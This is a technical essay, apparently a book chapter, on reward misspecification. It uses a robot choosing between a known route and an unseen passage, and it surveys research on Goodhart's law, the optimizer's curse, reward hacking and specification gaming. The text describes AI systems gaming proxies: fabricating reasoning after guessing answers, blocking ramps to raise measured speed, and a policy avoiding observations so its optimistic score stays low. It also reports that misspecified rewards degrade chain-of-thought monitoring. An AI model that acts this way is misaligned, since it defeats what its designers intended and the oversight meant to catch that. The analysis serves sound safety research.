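Worst-case planning also needs a point of comparison. If one option's features are all zero, that option scores zero under every weight, and the robot chooses it unless the alternative is better under all of them. The zero point of a feature is usually arbitrary, so there is little reason to favor that option. The best of three solutions tested was to measure each path against the average terrain the robot would have met in training. When in doubt, the robot then prefers terrain similar to what the engineer tested.

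#### The Lavaland experiments

"Inverse Reward Design" tested its method in a simulated grid world called Lavaland. The training map was 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, and the test maps had 5 per cent lava. The paper measured the share of runs in which the robot entered a lava cell.

In the simplest version, the robot could recognise lava, but the written reward gave lava no reliable value. A second version had two sensors whose readings agreed on every terrain in training. On the test maps, one sensor read lava as the target and the other read it as grass. A robot that took the reward literally could head for the lava, while the cautious robot went to a target on which both sensors agreed. In both versions, the cautious robot entered lava much less often than the literal one.

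In the harder versions, the robot had no lava detector and saw 50 numbers per cell, whose distribution depended on the terrain. When the designer fitted the reward directly to these numbers, using 1,000 examples of the known terrains, the method worked about as well as before. When the designer first trained a classifier for dirt, grass and target and attached rewards to its output, every method did much worse. With many cells on the map, the classifier was fairly likely to mistake at least one lava cell for the target.

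These results show that the robot can avoid a hazard nobody mentioned, but they don't measure what it loses by being cautious. A robot that never left the start would also have scored perfectly on avoiding lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot would also avoid an unexpected pot of gold. Their method needs a set of candidate rewards that includes something close to the true one. It also assumes that designers' errors follow a simple pattern, which the experiments didn't test on people.

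### When leaving something out is costly

Lava is harmful in itself, but a missing term can also do damage by making resources available to the robot. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove when this happens. In their model, a person cares about $L$ attributes of the world, and more of each is better. A robot optimises a proxy that includes only some of them. The proof needs three further assumptions:

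- The attributes compete for resources. A constraint $C(s)\le 0$ limits which states $s$ are possible, and $C$ rises strictly with every attribute.
- For any level of utility, the possible states that reach it form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than that level.
- At least one omitted attribute can fall low enough before it reaches its minimum.

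Under these assumptions, optimising the proxy eventually pushes true utility down to any chosen level, provided the omitted attribute can fall far enough. The proof starts from the state with the highest proxy score among those with acceptable true utility. Lowering an omitted attribute slightly makes it possible to raise a rewarded one, which improves the proxy score. The state with the highest proxy score overall must therefore have unacceptable true utility.

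The paper's example is a system that recommends content. True utility is the sum of ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The proxy counts only ad revenue and engagement quality. Suppose these two start at 1 each and the other two at 7 each.

| Stage | Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy | True utility |
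|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Halfway | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Proxy at its maximum | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first, optimising the proxy helps. A designer who checked halfway would find the best state available and see no reason to stop. The final loss is moderate because resource use here depends on the square of diversity, so pushing diversity below zero would free no resources. The unlimited losses in the theorem require an attribute that can keep falling and freeing resources.

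If an omitted attribute doesn't compete with the rewarded ones, $C$ doesn't depend on it, so the first assumption fails. Lowering that attribute doesn't let the robot raise any other, so the swap doesn't improve the proxy score. The robot has no incentive to damage or protect the attribute.

The fork works the same way. If looking carried no penalty, the naive policy and looking first would get the same optimistic score, and the signal would no longer push the robot towards the naive policy.

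#### Ties between good and bad behaviour

*The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) proves that a language model's policy can be optimal for the training reward but suboptimal for the true reward, which is the training reward plus a missing reward. This happens if the policy sometimes reaches a state where another action ties with the one it takes under the training reward but is better under the missing reward.

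For example, a user might ask for a correct answer in a particular format, while the training reward checks only correctness. If a correct answer is worth 1 and the format another 0.2, a model that answers correctly but ignores the format gets the full training reward of 1, but only 1 of the 1.2 available under the true reward. Xu calls such a model a "clever slacker". He explains fabricated reasoning the same way. If only the final answer earns a reward, a model can guess it and then write a plausible justification.

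Ties are easier to fix than conflicts. Xu proves that an arbitrarily small change to the reward can break a tie between two actions in favour of the better one. In the fork example, any bonus for looking would be enough if looking counted as no distance, but the bonus would have to exceed 1 metre if looking counted as 1 metre.

Leaving a term out of the reward can also make the effects of the omission harder to notice. A designer might look for missing terms by reading the model's chain of thought, the text it writes before it answers. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* trains one model on a misspecified reward and a control on the true reward, so that differences between them can be attributed to the reward. The misspecified reward made the chain of thought less useful for monitoring.

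#### Including everything is not enough

Neth (2026) also examines when maximising a proxy is harmful in *Against Proxy Optimization*, and argues that the answer creates problems for applying decision theory. According to *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026), Neth finds the omitted-attributes model insightful but too narrow, because a proxy can include every attribute and still be simpler than the true goal.

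Cross and colleagues analyse proxies of this kind, which get the exchange rates between attributes wrong. Their example is a system that runs a restaurant on a fixed budget and cares about both the number of meals and customer satisfaction. If it gives meals enough weight, it buys the cheapest ingredients and sacrifices satisfaction completely. Including every attribute guarantees an outcome where no attribute can improve without another getting worse, so the system doesn't waste resources. But people may value some of these efficient outcomes very little, and Cross and colleagues prove that each one results from optimising some proxy of this kind.

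They also prove that a proxy can agree with human values almost everywhere and still lead to the worst outcome. At a railway junction with two switches, for example, a proxy might value three of the four settings correctly but give the top score to the fourth, which makes the trains crash. The proof shows that such proxies can exist but doesn't show how often training produces them. Cross and colleagues expect most natural proxies that pass a strict test to be well aligned.

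### Why looking does not settle what the designer wants

Collecting more information can correct the robot's assumption about an unknown cell, but it doesn't supply a term missing from the reward. When the robot looks at the passage, it replaces an unknown $\phi$ with the right one. When it drives onto lava, it also learns $\phi$ exactly, but its reward still gives lava a weight of zero.

A missing reward term differs from the usual reinforcement learning problem of unfamiliar states. In *When a Reinforcement Learning Agent Encounters Unknown Unknowns*, Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025) consider an agent that reaches a state it didn't know existed. They have the agent start by giving the state the average value of all known states. They assume that new states are very probably worth no more than this, which makes the average an optimistic estimate, and prove that the agent's average loss per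 episode shrinks towards zero. The method works because the environment gives the true reward on every visit, whereas no number of visits reveals a term missing from the reward.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, make this separation a formal assumption. In their model, the true reward is statistically independent of what the agent can bring about, so learning about the environment reveals nothing about the designer's values. All the information has to come from the designer. They prove that an agent that perfectly optimises a proxy $\hat r$ can be safe only if the proxy contains enough information about the true reward $r^*$:

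$$I(r^*;\hat r)\;\ge\;\frac{1}{p}\;d_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\mathrm{Bern}(V)\,\|\,\mathrm{Bern}(v)\big).$$

The left side is measured in bits. $V$ is the lowest expected reward that counts as safe, and $v$ is roughly what the agent would achieve by optimising an arbitrary reward. The function $d_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far apart $V$ and $v$ are. The number $p$ is the highest average chance that a capable agent could bring about any one outcome. If $p$ is small, most of the outcomes that the designer approves of will be unattainable, so the proxy has to cover many alternatives.

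This bound depends heavily on its parameters. With $V=0.5$, $v=0.01$ and $p$ at one in a million, it is about 2.3 million bits, or less than 300 kilobytes, which a designer could easily supply. For an agent that maintains a company's software, Marklund and colleagues suggest much larger numbers: terabytes to specify one safe outcome and millions or billions of alternatives. They also assume that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of others, although a second version of the theorem allows for groups of outcomes with the same value. By comparison, 1,000 unknown cells contain at most 1,000 bits, and the robot can collect them all with its scanner.

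Complete independence is too strong an assumption for a real building. A rope across a doorway or a worn path around a lawn is evidence of what people want, and Marklund and colleagues list learning from the environment as a possible remedy, along with asking the designer and getting feedback during operation. But such evidence needs interpretation, since the rope could be there to protect either the floor or the robot. Watching people more closely doesn't remove the ambiguity, because behaviour alone doesn't reveal the preferences of people who act irrationally, which Cross and colleagues note was proved in earlier work. Even the designer may be unable to state their own preferences in full. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), which builds on the lava method, assumes that the designer knows the true reward only implicitly.

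People face the same difficulty when they hire each other. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, point out that contracts are usually incomplete, perhaps necessarily, and that people rely on structures outside the contract to fill the gaps. A removal firm whose contract doesn't mention the neighbour's fence still knows not to drive through it. A robot optimising a written reward that omits the fence gives it zero weight, unless someone builds in a way for the robot to draw on those outside rules.

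## Whether this is Goodhart's law

In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, Charles Goodhart wrote that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it to control something. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, quote this wording and note that later writers extended it considerably. The popular version is "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", which Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, credit to Strathern (1997).

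Both versions require a relationship that held before anyone exploited it. The optimistic estimate has such a relationship to the true cost only for some policies, so whether the naive policy is a case of Goodhart's law depends on which policies the designer was looking at when the signal seemed good.

### Four ways a proxy can fail

Manheim and Garrabrant say a Goodhart effect occurs when optimisation causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse. They distinguish four variants by what causes the collapse.

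| Variant | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Choosing a high score also chooses a large error | A student's best result in ten exams owes something to luck |
| Extremal | Extreme scores occur where the usual relationship no longer holds | A wind gauge reads too low in winds stronger than its design allows |
| Causal | Acting on the proxy changes its relationship to the goal | A teacher raises the grades, and nobody learns anything |
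| Adversarial | Someone with other goals exploits the proxy | People breed cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones |

The extremal variant fits the optimistic estimate best. Counting unknown cells as free can only make a route look shorter, so the lowest scores tend to come from routes through unseen space. Selecting for low scores therefore moves training away from policies whose scores are accurate and towards policies whose scores are too low. Manheim and Garrabrant call this a change in regime, and model it as a goal that differs from the metric by one amount below a threshold and another above it. In the fork at $q=0.5$, the signal is exact for the known route and 13 metres too low for the naive policy.

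The regressional variant partly fits. In its simplest model, the metric is the goal plus random noise, so an option with a very high score probably has both a good true value and an error in its favour. Training on the optimistic signal also favours policies with large errors, but these errors are systematic. They have the same sign on every map and grow as a policy relies more on unseen space.

The causal variant of Goodhart's law doesn't apply as long as the same cells are unknown for every policy, because training then changes only the policy. It would apply if a policy could lower its score by keeping cells out of view.

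The adversarial variant needs a second party with goals, and a building has none. Manheim and Garrabrant do include cases where a regulator rewards an agent according to the metric and the agent's search for high scores produces an extremal effect. A designer who trains a robot is in a similar position to the regulator. But the robot has no aims apart from the signal, so calling the case adversarial explains no more than calling it extremal.

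### The optimizer's curse

The regressional variant has a close counterpart in decision analysis. In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) show that when a decision maker estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate, the chosen option's estimate is too high on average, even if every estimate is right on average. The decision maker should therefore expect to be disappointed.

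Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof. Let $v_i$ be the true value of option $i$ and $\tilde v_i$ its estimate. Let $w$ be the option with the highest estimate and $b$ the option that really is best. Then

$$\tilde v_w-v_w\;\ge\;\tilde v_w-v_b\;\ge\;\tilde v_b-v_b.$$

The first inequality holds because no option is worth more than $b$, and the second holds because no option has a higher estimate than $w$. The estimate for $b$ is right on average, so the right-hand side averages zero, and the winner's error on the left can't average less than zero.

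The effect grows with the number of options. If they are all worth the same and their estimates have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate is too high by 0.56 on average with two options, 0.85 with three and 1.54 with ten. The curse is weaker when the options really differ, because the best one then often has the highest estimate without a large error in its favour. Smith and Winkler at first understated the curse in this case because of an error in their simulation, which they reported in a *Correction to* the paper (2007). With three options spaced one standard deviation apart, the average disappointment is 0.54, not 0.22, even though the best option is chosen 73 per cent of the time.

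Errors that all options share do less harm. Smith and Winkler give an example with two equally good options, where each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by the same amount. If the errors are independent, the winner's estimate is too high 75 per cent of the time, because an option whose estimate is too high wins whenever there is at least one. If the two errors are always the same, the winner's estimate is too high only half the time, and its average error is zero.

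The fork shows how random error differs from error caused by an assumption. At $q=0.5$, a real trip with the naive policy covers either 10 or 36 metres, which is 13 metres below or above the expected 23. The optimistic signal is always 13 metres too low. Averaging over 100 real trips reduces the typical error to 1.3 metres, but averaging the signal over 100 partial maps still leaves it 13 metres too low.

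A designer who tries each of the three policies on one real trip and keeps the one that performs best will choose the naive policy half the time. With 100 trips for each policy, the chance of choosing it falls below one in a million. A designer who relies on the optimistic signal will choose the naive policy every time, no matter how many maps there are.

A common remedy for the optimizer's curse is to evaluate rules on data that were not used to fit them. Li (2026), in *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?*, tested this remedy on rules that decide who gets a treatment when the budget covers only some people. It reduced the size of the bias by 58 to 92 per cent in eight settings with known effects. This method evaluates the procedure that produces the rules rather than any single rule, since each part of the data yields a slightly different one. Using separate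 data only for an auxiliary model of outcomes made the bias worse.

Assuming that unobserved space is free causes an error that new partial maps wouldn't reduce, and this error can occur together with error from chance. Li, Kuhn and Sutter (2025) point out in *Towards Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning* that the highest estimated reward among policies is biased upward for any fixed amount of recorded data, even if the method of evaluating each policy is unbiased. More data would average out the error from chance but leave the error from the assumption.

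Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior expectation, which pulls extreme values towards it. This doesn't help in the fork if it is applied equally to all options. Moving the three scores halfway towards 15 metres gives 17.5 for the known route, 13 for looking first and 12.5 for the naive policy, which still scores best. The designer would have to be more sceptical of the naive policy's score than of the others, which requires some idea of how often passages are blocked.

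### Does anything collapse?

One could reasonably object to calling this a Goodhart effect. The designer chose a bad formula, so the optimistic signal is wrong before training starts, and optimisation does not break a relationship that once held between the signal and the true outcome. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) uses the term in a way that supports this objection, applying it only when optimising a proxy first improves the true outcome and later makes it worse.

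But the fork can produce this pattern. Suppose a robot starts by taking the known route, then learns to look first, and later learns that it can skip the look.

| Stage of training | Optimistic signal | True cost at $q=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| Known route | 20 | 20 |
| Look first | 11 | 16 |
| Naive policy | 10 | 23 |

The signal improves at both steps, while the true cost falls by 4 metres and then rises by 7. A designer who measured the true cost after the first step would conclude that the signal was working. The formula was wrong all along, but like a wind gauge that fails only in storms, it does no damage until something moves the system into the region where the flaw matters.

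This reply doesn't work for every training run. If training starts at the naive policy, the signal is already at its optimum, so the robot keeps its bad policy. This is lock-in without collapse. A designer might start there by having the robot copy a planner that uses the free-space assumption. If training starts with looking first, or jumps from the known route to the naive policy, the true cost only gets worse.

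The pattern also requires $q$ to be between 0.1 and $15/16$, the range in which looking first is the best of the three.

Neth uses a broader notion, proxy failure, which includes cases where the true value falls immediately. By that definition, most of these exceptions still count. The difference matters somewhat in practice, though, because a signal that does harm from the start fails its first real test, while one that helps at first can pass several tests before it fails.

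### Why the true reward rises and then falls

Karwowski and colleagues measured how often the pattern appears when nobody has designed the proxy to fail. They generated small decision problems, including grids, grids with a cliff, trees, and problems with random transitions between up to 512 states. For each problem, they drew two random reward functions, treated one as the true reward, and blended the two in different proportions to make ten proxies. They optimised each proxy under increasing pressure and recorded how much true reward the resulting policies earned.

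Of 30,400 data points, 19.3 per cent showed a drop from an earlier peak. This is good evidence that the pattern doesn't need a contrived example, but it doesn't show how often real rewards fail, because the proxies were random blends rather than mistakes that people make. The share was higher for proxies that researchers wrote by hand to study the problem. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) cites an earlier experiment in which such proxies led to reward hacking in 5 of 9 settings.

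Karwowski and colleagues give a geometric explanation. They represent each policy as a point whose coordinates are how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later steps counting less. The points for all possible policies fill a shape with flat faces. A reward function corresponds to a direction in this space, and a policy earns more reward the further its point lies in that direction.

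If the proxy and the true reward point less than 90 degrees apart, a step in the proxy's direction from inside the shape also increases the true reward. Eventually the path reaches a face and has to turn along it, in whatever direction still increases the proxy. This new direction can be more than 90 degrees from the true reward, and then the true reward starts to fall. Each new face turns the path again, so the risk grows as optimisation continues.

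For the fork, the shape is a triangle whose corners are the three behaviours. Every other point is a policy that chooses among them with particular probabilities. When $q=0.6$, the true costs are 20 metres for the known route, 15 for looking first and 20.4 for the naive policy. At this value of $q$, the angle between the signal and the true cost is 69 degrees.

Suppose the learner starts by choosing each of the three behaviours a third of the time, with an average true cost of 18.5 metres. The fastest way to improve the signal is to make the known route rarer and the other two behaviours more common. By the time the known route has disappeared, the true cost has fallen to 17.8 metres. The learner can then improve the signal only by shifting from looking first to the naive policy, which raises the true cost to 20.4 metres.

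At $q=0.5$, the angle is slightly more than 90 degrees. The true cost stays at about 19.7 metres until the known route has disappeared, then rises to 23. A learner that moves this way never gets the improvement from 20 to 16 metres, because it adopts looking first and the naive policy at the same time. The reply to the objection therefore depends on both where the learner starts and how it moves.

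#### Stopping early

The same geometry leads to a rule for when to stop. Let $J_1(\pi_i)$ be the proxy reward of the policy at step $i$, $\eta^{\pi_i}$ its point in the shape, and $\theta$ the largest angle that the designer thinks possible between the proxy $R_1$ and the true reward. Training should stop at the first step where

$$\frac{J_1(\pi_{i+1})-J_1(\pi_i)}{\lVert\eta^{\pi_{i+1}}-\eta^{\pi_i}\rVert}\;<\;\sin(\theta)\,\lVert M R_1\rVert.$$

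The left side is the proxy reward gained per unit of distance. On the right, $M$ keeps only the part of the reward that can distinguish between policies, and the length of that part, $\lVert MR_1\rVert$, is the rate of gain on an unobstructed path. The rule therefore stops training when the rate of gain drops below $\sin(\theta)$ times the unobstructed rate.

In the fork at $q=0.6$, $\sin(69°)$ is about 0.93. Progress from the centre is unobstructed, so training continues. Along the edge between looking first and the naive policy, the rate is only 9 per cent of what it was, so training stops there with a true cost of 17.8 metres. The rule avoids the rise to 20.4 metres but doesn't reach the 15 metres that always looking first would give.

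Karwowski and colleagues found the same trade-off in their experiments. The rule prevented every drop but lost 10 to 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the size and type of environment. The loss is large because the rule stops as soon as any true reward within the angle $\theta$ could fall, even if most of the others would still rise.

The guarantee also fails if the designer sets $\theta$ too low. In the fork, the correct angle depends on $q$, so a designer who knows nothing about how often passages are open can't set it properly.

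### Two definitions of reward hacking

Skalse and colleagues call a proxy and a true reward hackable if there are two policies that the two rewards rank in strictly opposite order. This definition doesn't depend on what happens during training. In their example, a robot cleans for an owner who cares equally about three rooms. A reward for cleaning only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen. A reward for cleaning the attic and the bedroom isn't hackable, provided that the robot never chooses at random whether to clean a room.

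In the fork at $q=0.5$, the signal ranks two of the three pairs in the wrong order, and both pairs include the naive policy. If the robot can only choose one of the three behaviours outright, the signal stops being hackable once $q$ reaches $15/16$.

The definition becomes much stricter when random policies are included. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all policies, a proxy is hackable unless it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does or one of the two rewards is constant. Suppose $q=0.95$. The true costs are 11.3 metres for the naive policy, 11.5 for looking first and 20 for the known route, and the signal puts them in the same order. But a robot that randomly enters the passage on 95 per cent of trips and takes the known route on the rest has a signal of 10.5, better than the 11 for looking first, and a true cost of 11.7, which is worse. In this example the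 signal is unhackable only at $q=1$, when the passage is certain to be open.

Almost every imperfect signal meets this definition, so a designer can't use it to identify the dangerous ones. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that the definition is arguably too strict, and that a hackable proxy may never lead to hacking because training may not find the bad policies. For the optimistic signal, the derivation gives a reason to expect hacking, because the naive policy is the signal's optimum and a good learner will tend towards it.

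They also warn that simple behaviours with a low proxy reward and a high true reward may appear early in training and lead the designer to trust the proxy. Looking first can be such a behaviour in the fork.

#### Correlation under a base policy

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, offer a definition that comes closer to the objection. It starts from a base policy, such as ordinary human behaviour or the system already in use. A reward $\tilde R$ counts as a proxy for the true reward $R$ only if the two correlate positively over the states and actions that the base policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when a policy $\pi$ that someone has optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy:

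$$\operatorname{corr}_{\text{base}}(\tilde R,R)=r>0\qquad\text{and}\qquad J(\pi,R)<J(\pi_{\text{base}},R).$$

The first condition excludes signals that were never any good. Maximising the negative of the true reward gives terrible results, but Laidlaw and colleagues argue that this isn't hacking, because the negative was never a reasonable proxy. The second condition sets a threshold, so a merely mediocre result doesn't count as hacking.

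One example from Laidlaw and colleagues is a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars help to regulate traffic. The true goal is short commutes and the proxy is high average speed, and the two are correlated under ordinary driving. When they optimised average speed, the self-driving cars blocked the on-ramps, so traffic on the highway moved freely while the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely.

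The table gives the true reward in all five of their test environments. The last column is for training with a penalty on visiting states and actions that are rare under the base policy.

| Environment | Base policy | Trained on the proxy | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic response | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 |
| Glucose monitoring (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 |
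| Language model with human feedback | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 |
| Tomato-watering grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 |

Every proxy correlated with the true reward under the base policy, but optimising any of them without the penalty led to a worse result than the base policy. With the penalty, the result was better than the base policy's. However, this is the result for the best penalty strength tested, and finding that strength requires access to the true reward, which a designer with only a proxy doesn't have.

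We can apply the definition to the fork by treating each trip as a single choice among the three behaviours. At $q=0.5$, whether the fork meets the definition depends on the base policy.

| Base policy | Correlation | True cost before | True cost after | Reward hacking? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known route and looking first, equally often | 1 | 18 | 23 | Yes |
| All three behaviours, equally often | −0.01 | 19.7 | 23 | No, never a proxy |
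| Always naive | Undefined | 23 | 23 | No, nothing changes |

The objection is therefore right about a designer who has seen all three behaviours, since the signal gives that designer almost no information about the true cost, but wrong about one who has seen only careful robots, among which a better score has always meant a shorter trip. The signal and the training result are the same for both designers.

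The threshold can also change whether the naive policy counts as hacking. At $q=0.8$, the careful base policy takes 16.5 metres and the naive policy takes 15.2, so Laidlaw and colleagues wouldn't call it hacking. The signal is still hackable by Skalse and colleagues' definition, because looking first takes only 13 metres.

The penalty comes from a theorem about how much true reward must rise when proxy reward rises. The theorem applies only to policies that take actions the base policy sometimes takes. With the careful base policy, this rules out entering the passage without looking. Under that restriction, proxy and true reward are perfectly correlated, so optimising the signal leads the robot to always look first, which is the best policy at $q=0.5$. This works only because the base policy already looks sometimes. If the base policy always took the known route, the same restriction would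 keep the robot there.

### When the error has heavy tails

Random errors can do more harm than the optimizer's curse suggests. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* (2023), an essay on the forum LessWrong, models a score $U$ as the sum of true value $V$ and an independent error $X$. If both are normal with mean zero and the same spread, the expected true value is half the score. An option with a score of 10 then has an expected true value of 5, and choosing a higher score still gives a better option on average.

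The result changes if the error has a heavy tail, meaning that extreme values are much more common than under a normal distribution, and the true value has a sufficiently lighter tail. An extreme score then almost always comes from an extreme error, so as selection gets stricter, the expected true value eventually falls back to that of an option chosen at random. The essay calls this catastrophic Goodhart.

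Kwa and colleagues show that the usual penalty for letting a language model drift from its reference model doesn't rule out Goodhart's law. If the reference model's rewards have a heavy tail, some policy has an arbitrarily high expected reward and almost no drift. It behaves like the reference model nearly all the time and very rarely produces an answer with an enormous reward. Its answers may be no more useful than the reference model's.

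To see whether this is likely in practice, Kwa and colleagues used small reward models, with up to 7 billion parameters, to score 30,000 random sequences and 16,000 texts from a language model. The scores were mostly consistent with light tails, though one set was ambiguous. The tests covered a tiny part of the possible texts, and the researchers warn that future reward sources could have heavier tails.

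The optimistic signal fails in a different way, because its error in the fork depends on the policy. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents the catastrophic case. The signal in the fork is bounded, since an estimated route can't be shorter than the straight line to the goal, but the naive policy still scores highest.

According to the essay, choosing by score never does worse than choosing at random when the error is independent, but it can when the error is not. In the fork at $q=0.5$, choosing by the signal does worse than choosing at random among the three behaviours, with 23 metres against an average of 19.7.

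### Is the proxy to blame?

Neth argues that the trouble comes from maximising a fixed proxy, and that using a proxy isn't a mistake in itself. People use proxies because true value is often too hard to measure, and a proxy can improve decisions for a while. The optimistic estimate supports this view. It is useful when Paudel and Stein rule out policies with it, or when guided UCT uses it as a first guess, because the final decision then depends on real or simulated trips.

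Neth states two conditions under which maximising a proxy goes wrong. Minimal Balance holds if the best possible state has more than the minimum of at least one thing that the proxy omits. Maximising the proxy drives every omitted thing to its minimum, so it misses the best state. Actual Balance is stronger, and holds if some omitted thing is above its minimum today and every state with that thing at its minimum is worse than today's. Maximising the proxy then eventually leaves people worse off than when they started.

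The fork isn't an exact instance of this model, but the conditions can be applied to it if looking is treated as the omitted thing. Minimal Balance holds for $q$ between 0.1 and $15/16$, where the best policy includes looking. Actual Balance holds at $q=0.5$ for a robot that already looks first, since both ways of not looking take more than 16 metres. It doesn't hold for a robot that takes the known route, because that robot already doesn't look.

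Neth also distinguishes the ideal proxy loss, which compares the result with the best available, from the actual proxy loss, which compares it with the starting point. For a robot that starts on the known route at $q=0.5$, the ideal loss is 7 metres per trip and the actual loss is 3. At $q=0.8$, the ideal loss is 2.2 metres and the actual loss is −4.8, so maximising the wrong signal still improves on the known route. The ideal loss is also the most that a designer should give up, per trip, to find out the true costs and optimise them instead.

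One remedy that Neth considers is to optimise a proxy until things get worse, then stop and build a better one. This requires knowing only whether the true value is rising or falling, but that can be hard to tell if the effects are delayed or have other causes. The test is relatively easy for a robot. In the fork at $q=0.5$, about 16 real trips with each policy are enough to make the expected 7-metre gap between looking first and the naive policy twice as large as its standard error.

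## Specification gaming: when a policy gains by keeping things unseen

So far, the same cells have been unknown for every policy. But a real robot has some control over what it sees, because it can turn its camera, take a corridor with a better view or set off without looking. If the learning signal counts everything unseen as harmless, a policy can improve its score by seeing less.

Gaining by keeping things unseen is a kind of specification gaming. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines the term as behaviour that meets an objective as written without achieving what the designer intended. In one of the roughly 60 examples the group had collected, a robot arm was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, so the arm flipped the block over. Specification gaming therefore doesn't require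 anything to be unseen, since the signal here measured the height correctly but height was the wrong thing to reward.

Krakovna and colleagues blame the task specification for such behaviour, not the learning algorithm. Designers make assumptions without noticing them, and a very good algorithm may exploit a slight mistake that a poorer one would miss. Designers can easily overlook a default value for unobserved cells, especially if it comes with the mapping software.

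### Naive policies and gaming policies

In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) built small test environments that score the agent with a performance function it never sees. They class a problem as one of specification, rather than robustness, when this function differs from the reward the agent receives. In the fork, the true cost corresponds to the hidden function and differs from the optimistic signal, so the naive policy results from a specification problem.

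That doesn't yet make the naive policy a case of gaming. *Specification gaming examples in AI*, a post introducing a list of recorded cases, uses the term only for clear hacks and excludes solutions that are merely suboptimal. A robot that walks into an unseen passage is doing what would be sensible if the passage were open.

A naive policy picks the best route under the default assumption, given whatever cells happen to be unknown. A gaming policy leaves more cells unknown when the program computes the signal, so that the default applies to more of them. We can tell the two apart without asking about motives by offering the robot a free view of the passage. Under the naive policy, the robot takes the shortest route on its current map and replans if it happens to see that the passage is blocked. Under a gaming policy, it goes out of its way to avoid the view.

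### Revealing a cell cannot lower an optimistic cost

Let $K$ be the set of cells the robot has observed in a building $w$. Write $w^+_K$ for the map that shows these cells as they are and all others as free, and $d(w^+_K)$ for the length of the shortest path to the goal on that map. Now suppose the robot observes more cells, so that $K$ grows to $K'$. The new map contains every obstacle on the old one and perhaps some others. Every path that is open on the new map was therefore open on the old one, and the shortest path can't have become shorter:

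$$d(w^+_K)\;\le\;d(w^+_{K'})\;\le\;d(w).$$

The last term is the length of the shortest path in the real building, which the estimate reaches once the robot has seen everything. The proof assumes that the building doesn't change and the sensor is accurate. If the robot mistook a free cell for a blocked one, correcting the mistake could lower the estimate.

Suppose the learning signal is the estimate at the moment of commitment, meaning the distance counted so far plus the shortest path on the robot's current map. A designer might choose this to save simulation time, ending each episode when the robot picks a route and letting a planner estimate the rest. If the robot drives $\ell$ metres to a place $x$ and observes $K'$ on the way, its score satisfies

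$$\ell+d_x(w^+_{K'})\;\ge\;\ell+d_x(w^+_K)\;\ge\;d(w^+_K),$$

where $d_x$ is the shortest distance from $x$. The first inequality is the result above. The second holds because driving to $x$ and continuing from there is one way to reach the goal on the original map, so it can't be shorter than the shortest. The robot gets the best possible score, $d(w^+_K)$, by committing at once without looking.

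In the fork, committing to the passage without looking scores 10. Looking first scores 11 if the passage is open and 21 if it is blocked, or 16 on average at $q=0.5$. Under the earlier signal, looking first scored 11 because the whole trip was scored as if the passage were open. Here the estimate includes what the robot finds when it looks at the real passage, so the penalty for looking rises from 1 metre to 6 on average.

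For other values of $q$, looking first scores $21-10q$, which is its true cost, so the signal is accurate for a robot that looks but too low for one that enters the passage without looking. The gap between the two scores is $11-10q$, so the signal penalizes looking most when the passage is most likely to be blocked.

Now suppose the robot can see the state of the passage through a window beside the starting point, without travelling any further, and can avoid the window by taking a 4-metre detour. If it passes the window, it scores 10 or 20, which averages 15. If it takes the detour and enters the passage without having seen its state, it scores 14. Training on this signal therefore favours the detour, although the true average distance rises from 15 metres to 27. At $q=0.5$, any detour shorter than 5 metres improves the score.

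#### The same result with unknown cells blocked

If the default is that unknown cells are blocked, each new observation can only remove obstacles from the map, so the inequalities reverse:

$$d(w^-_K)\;\ge\;d(w^-_{K'})\;\ge\;d(w).$$

An observation can then only lower the estimated distance or leave it unchanged. In the fork, a robot that commits without looking has only the known route on its map and scores 20. Looking first scores 16 on average at $q=0.5$, so this signal rewards looking. The earlier signal that assumed the passage was blocked did not reward looking, because it also assumed that the robot would find the passage blocked when it looked.

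The pessimistic version can reward too much looking. It favours looking whenever $q$ is above 0.1, even above $15/16$, where entering the passage directly is actually better. In the fork, this loses at most 1 metre because a look counts as only 1 metre, but the loss would be larger if looking took longer.

#### Paying for observations

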